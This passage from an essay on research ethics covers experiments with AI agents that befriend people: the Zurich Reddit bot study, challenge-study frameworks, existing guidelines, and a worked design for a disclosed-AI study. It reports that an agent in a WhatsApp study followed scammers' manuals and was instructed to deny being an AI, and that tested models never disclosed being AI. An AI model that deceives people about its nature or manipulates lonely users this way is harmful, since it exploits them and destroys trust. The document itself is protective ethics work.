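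The university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. This seems inconsistent with the formal warning, since universities do not usually discipline people who have left. If the university's account is right, none of its researchers or students worked on the experiment while it ran, even though the team kept citing the university's approval.

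## Rules and study designs that would reduce the harm

Researchers can study how people respond to friendly software without repeating what went wrong on r/ChangeMyView. One model is the "challenge studies" used in some vaccine trials, where doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers who know the risks, and medical staff monitor them. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares these trials with research that deliberately exposes people or communities to a social risk, such as deception or a loss of privacy, to learn from what happens.

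Bot experiments are social challenge studies in this sense. So are surveys that show people conspiracy theories, and an experiment in which University of Minnesota researchers sent the maintainers of Linux code without telling them it was flawed, to expose weaknesses in their review process.

Sen and colleagues propose a framework with twelve headings: scientific rationale, public engagement, absence of alternatives, a suitable organiser, informed consent, deception, benefits and harms, risk minimisation, third-party risks, selection of participants, payment and the right to withdraw. All but deception also appear in their list for medical challenge studies, where volunteers know that doctors are infecting them.

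Most of these headings would apply to any research on people. The comparison with infection is most useful for deciding how much exposure to allow, how to stop it from spreading, and whom to expose.

In studies that deliberately infect volunteers, doctors try to use the smallest dose of the pathogen that will answer the question. For an agent that befriends people, the dose would be how often it writes, for how many days and how intimately. Nobody knows how the harm rises with that dose, but researchers can measure the harm their own methods do. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, who asked people 18 questions about conspiracy theories and found that belief in them rose by 3%. Rewording the questions so that people could choose between the conspiracy theory and another explanation removed most of the effect.

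A participant in a bot study can affect people outside it by repeating a bot's false claim to a friend or telling the bot a friend's secret, much as an infected volunteer can infect a neighbour. Online studies have no real equivalent of the isolation wards used to prevent infections from spreading.

Medical researchers often choose healthy young adults, but Sen and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out what a "healthy" participant is online. Loneliness is an obvious risk factor when an agent offers friendship. Excluding lonely people would protect them during the study, but researchers would learn little about the people in most danger, since Gressel and colleagues found that scammers look for signs of loneliness when choosing victims.

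The medical model fits worst when people don't know they are in a study, because they can't leave it or ask for help. For these studies, Sen and colleagues call for most of the safeguards that Hurst described, including a debriefing and permission from the platform or its moderators. They also want researchers to limit how many people they expose, how often, and with how much emotional weight. This advice is sensible but loose, because a team could claim to have kept the emotional weight low without defining "high".

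### Existing guidelines

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), the standard guidance for computer security research, adapted the Belmont Report to research on information and communication technology. It kept the three Belmont principles of respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm and weighing risks against benefits) and justice in who bears the burdens. It added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which requires researchers to be open about their methods and accountable for their actions.

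Their most important change was to ask whether research could harm people, not only whether it has human subjects. That test would cover the bystanders in the Facebook experiment and the victims of any criminal who copies a published method.

Under *The Menlo Report*, consent to one study does not carry over to another, and one member of a group can't consent for the rest. Researchers should prepare for accidents, for instance by listing whom they would notify, and should destroy risky data after a reasonable period. An ethics board that waives consent may also waive the debriefing if learning about the deception would hurt people more than the deception did. This is reasonable for a fake phishing email that somebody deleted months ago, but dangerous for false friendships. The truth hurts more when a person has become more attached, so researchers could most easily justify skipping the debriefing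 in the studies that did the most harm.

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) has issued guidelines since 2002, though they have no legal force. Version 3.0 supplements the 2002 and 2012 versions and covers big data and AI. In it, AoIR asks researchers to consider ethics throughout a project and to protect themselves as well as their participants. The death threats after the Zurich experiment show why a study plan should cover researchers' safety. Sen and colleagues also draw on version 3.0 to warn that debriefing has limits in large or anonymous online studies.

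More recent guidance mostly concerns how to apply these principles. In August 2026, AoIR's members discussed how the guidelines had developed from 2002 to version 3.0, according to AoIR's *Reminder* (2026). *AOIR ETHICS IN ACTION*, a set of papers by Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2026), includes recommendations for research on Wikipedia, where researchers might expose anonymous users or ignore the community's expectations. Both worries apply to a bot that collects what people tell it.

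### Five designs compared

In medicine, researchers who want to infect volunteers have to show that no other method would work. Sen and colleagues point out that online researchers almost always have an alternative, such as a simulation or old data. Online researchers should therefore ask whether the alternative would give equally valid and realistic knowledge and, if they reject it, record why.

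| Design | What it protects | What realism it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Openly labelled bots on a real site | People's knowledge that they are dealing with software | How people treat a bot they take for human |
| Volunteers who learn about the AI afterwards | Bystanders and people who never agreed to any study | How people respond to a stranger who approaches them uninvited |
| A private network with paid participants | Real communities and participants' real friends | Old friendships and reputations that people could lose |
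| Simulated users | Everyone outside the simulation | Human behaviour itself |
| Analysis of bots already active | People who would otherwise meet another bot | Nothing in the setting, but researchers lose control over what the bots do |

Labelling a bot removes one deception but can leave others. The labelled bot in the Reddit award experiment still approached people without their consent, usually with praise that did not reflect their posts. Oda and colleagues had ethical approval but decided not to collect more data because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone.

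The researchers' debriefing was weaker. They thought private messages would not work because users were unlikely to remember the award, so they planned a public post on Reddit when the study was published. Few recipients are likely to see it. The researchers could at least have written to those who had sent a thank-you message, since these people had clearly noticed the award.

The WhatsApp study of romance-baiting protected its participants much more. They consented to anonymised logging of their chats. Gressel and colleagues screened them for severe distress at enrolment and allowed only text, with no links or media. Software scanned for words that suggested anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and an assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. A moderate alert would have paused both conversations and led to a phone call that day, while a severe one would have ended the session and sent the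 person to counselling. Participants got a scripted debriefing as soon as the study ended and could have their data deleted.

The researchers recorded no distress, but their alerts looked for words that suggest anxiety, which someone enjoying a false friendship won't use. One participant called spending time with the AI "almost addictive", which is arguably the harm to worry about, and the alerts were not designed to catch it. The ethics board also accepted that the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging, where people can't be sure who is writing to them. That comparison is generous, because the AI followed a plan based on scammers' manuals and few everyday contacts do.

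Running an experiment on a private network, as La Gatta and colleagues did to study how people spot bots, keeps strangers out of it. Researchers can control the network easily and contact everyone afterwards. But participants arrive without friends or a reputation, so they have little to lose by trusting the wrong account. Copying real profiles and friendships into the network would make it more lifelike, but it would use the data of people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers could avoid this by inventing the profiles.

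Sen and colleagues suggest running potentially harmful experiments on AI subjects instead of people. Simulated users are very useful for testing an agent before it meets anyone. Researchers could run the agent through a thousand simulated conversations and count how often it breaks a rule, for example by inventing a sick relative. Simulated users are much less useful for measuring favours that require a sacrifice, because they lose nothing by giving up an hour of their evening.

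Researchers can study bots that are already active without exposing anyone to new ones. When Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the comments from the Zurich experiment, they needed no ethics review because they used only the bots' public posts. But they could work only with the data available, so they could not compare the experiment's three conditions. Platforms hold far more such data from the fake accounts they remove, and could share it with researchers after deleting what real users wrote.

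A careful team could rehearse with simulated users first, then study conversations with volunteers, and go to a real site only to measure something that volunteers can't show, such as how many people answer a stranger's first message.

### Limits for agents that build relationships

General guidelines say little about software that makes friends. The experiments and the guidelines together suggest nine more specific rules:

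1. Fix the length and intimacy of the relationship in advance, as Gressel and colleagues did. An agent should also never say that it loves, misses or needs the participant.
2. Give the agent no invented trauma or credentials. A made-up hobby does little damage, but a made-up history of abuse invites people to share their own, and a made-up profession invites them to follow bad advice.
3. Set a ceiling on ties. It should be the lower of two numbers: how many participants the statistics require, and how many conversations the staff can read.
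4. Have a person read the conversations every day, with the authority to stop any of them.
5. Plan the ending. Participants should know from the start when the contact will stop, and a human should explain what happened.
6. Retire each persona after the study, since people who befriended it agreed to one study at most.
7. Delete what participants reveal about other people, and don't collect their contact lists at all.
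8. Consult the community before starting, and accept a refusal.
9. Withhold the parts of the method that a fraudster could copy.

The first rule has a drawback, because a short study can't measure lasting loyalty. Researchers could address this by recruiting people who have already used an AI companion for at least a year. The study would then create no new attachment, though researchers would still need to be careful about what the companion asks of participants.

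The eighth rule is hard to apply when participants have no forum or moderators. Sen and colleagues note that there is often no simple way to decide who belongs to a community. For research on false friendship, people who have lost money to romance scams would be good advisers, since they know how it feels to discover the deception.

The last rule conflicts with the usual duty to let others check the work. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code, its full instructions and the scammers' manual, but offered the code to verified researchers whose plans had passed an ethical review. They published their synthetic scam conversations and the code for testing content filters, and reported the weaknesses to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. This is a good compromise, but their paper still explains how each part of the agent works, so a skilled programmer could probably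 rebuild it.

Researchers who conceal the AI must also decide what the agent does when somebody sincerely asks whether it is a machine. The agent in the WhatsApp study was instructed to deny it. Gressel and colleagues also put five such questions to three companies' models, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI, so researchers can't rely on a model to refuse to lie. A stricter design would treat the question as a request to leave the study, end the conversation and debrief the person. It would lose the most suspicious participants, so its results would overstate how well an agent can deceive people.

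### A worked example

Researchers can tell participants that an agent is an AI and still test whether they will make a sacrifice to help it because it has helped them. The researchers need to conceal only what they are measuring.

In one study design, each participant spends ten minutes a day with each of two AI agents for three days. One agent helps with something the participant needs, such as a job application, and the other runs a general-knowledge quiz. On the third day, a computer randomly picks one of the agents to ask the participant for a favour. By then, everyone has had the same help and spent the same time with both agents, so the groups differ only in whether the agent that asks is the one that helped. People who drop out before the random choice can't bias the comparison.

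Researchers could build this with Simple Chat, an open-source tool for putting a language model inside an online survey (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025, *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*). Staff can read conversations during the study. The tool also accepts separate instructions for each participant, which could include a summary of the previous day's chat. Its controls against outsiders who obtain the link are off by default, so the team would have to switch them on.

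**Sample.** Suppose 20% of people would do the favour for the quiz agent, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% for the helpful one. With the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 135.

That makes 270 people. Nearly a third of those who enrolled in the WhatsApp study withdrew, so the team should recruit 400 adults and expect about 275 to finish. They would take part in batches of 50. If a reviewer needs five minutes a day for each person's chats, reading a batch's chats would take just over four hours a day.

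The participants also have to be human. *Digital Deception*, a case study in the journal *Ethics & Human Research*, reports that bots ruined the data from a 2025 online survey despite CAPTCHAs, location checks and behavioural tests. A short video call at enrolment would be a safer check, and staff could also use it to screen for distress.

**Consent.** *The Menlo Report* describes consent forms written for a reading age of about 14 or below. This one could read:

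> You will chat with two AI programs for about ten minutes each per day, for three days. No human will write the programs' messages, but researchers will read the chats every day. We want to learn how people deal with AI programs. We can't tell you everything we are testing until the end, because knowing might change what you do. The programs may ask you for things. You can say no to anything, and you can stop at any time. You will get $20 either way. We ask that you not tell the programs private things about other people, and we will delete any that you do share. At the end we will explain the whole study, and you can ask us to delete your data.

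The chosen agent asks the participant to spend 20 minutes checking its labels on photographs of street signs. It says that the work is dull, that there is no extra pay and that saying no is fine. It asks once and never mentions any help it gave. The request should be true, so the team gives the agents real photographs to label and publishes the corrected labels for others to use. The main result is the share of participants who finish the 20 minutes.

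**Stopping rule.** A chat stops if the participant mentions self-harm, seems distressed or says they depend on the agent, and a staff member phones the participant the same day. The whole study pauses after one serious harm, or if three people in a batch say an agent pressured them, and restarts only with the ethics board's approval. The team also checks the results once, halfway through, and ends the study early if the difference has a p-value below 0.005. Otherwise, the final threshold is 0.048, which keeps the overall false-positive risk at about 5%.

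**Debriefing.** As soon as a participant finishes or refuses the work, a researcher explains that the study mainly measured the favour and that chance decided which agent asked. Everyone then gets another $7, whether or not they helped. This pays for the 20 minutes without making the agent's statement about pay untrue. Participants have 30 days to withdraw their data. Two weeks later, the team asks whether they miss either agent, regret what they did or trust other people less. The team then deletes both agents' records of them.

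Even if far more people said yes to the helpful agent, the study could not show that they felt indebted to it, because they might simply like it more. Asking participants about liking and obligation would help, but people don't always know why they said yes. The share who agreed would also be a poor guide to how often people would agree outside the study. Volunteers may be unusually obliging, and some will suspect that the researchers want them to help. Both influences affect the two groups equally, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's rate.

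A null result would be inconclusive too. With about 137 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 10 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a true effect of 5 points. An effect of that size would give an operator with 10,000 contacts 500 extra favours.

The study also leaves out undisclosed AI agents, gifts of money and friendships that last for months. A version that hid the AI would need the stronger safeguards of the WhatsApp study. The version that discloses the AI should come first, because if people return favours that take real effort to an agent they know is a machine, there is less reason to deceive anyone to find out whether the danger exists.
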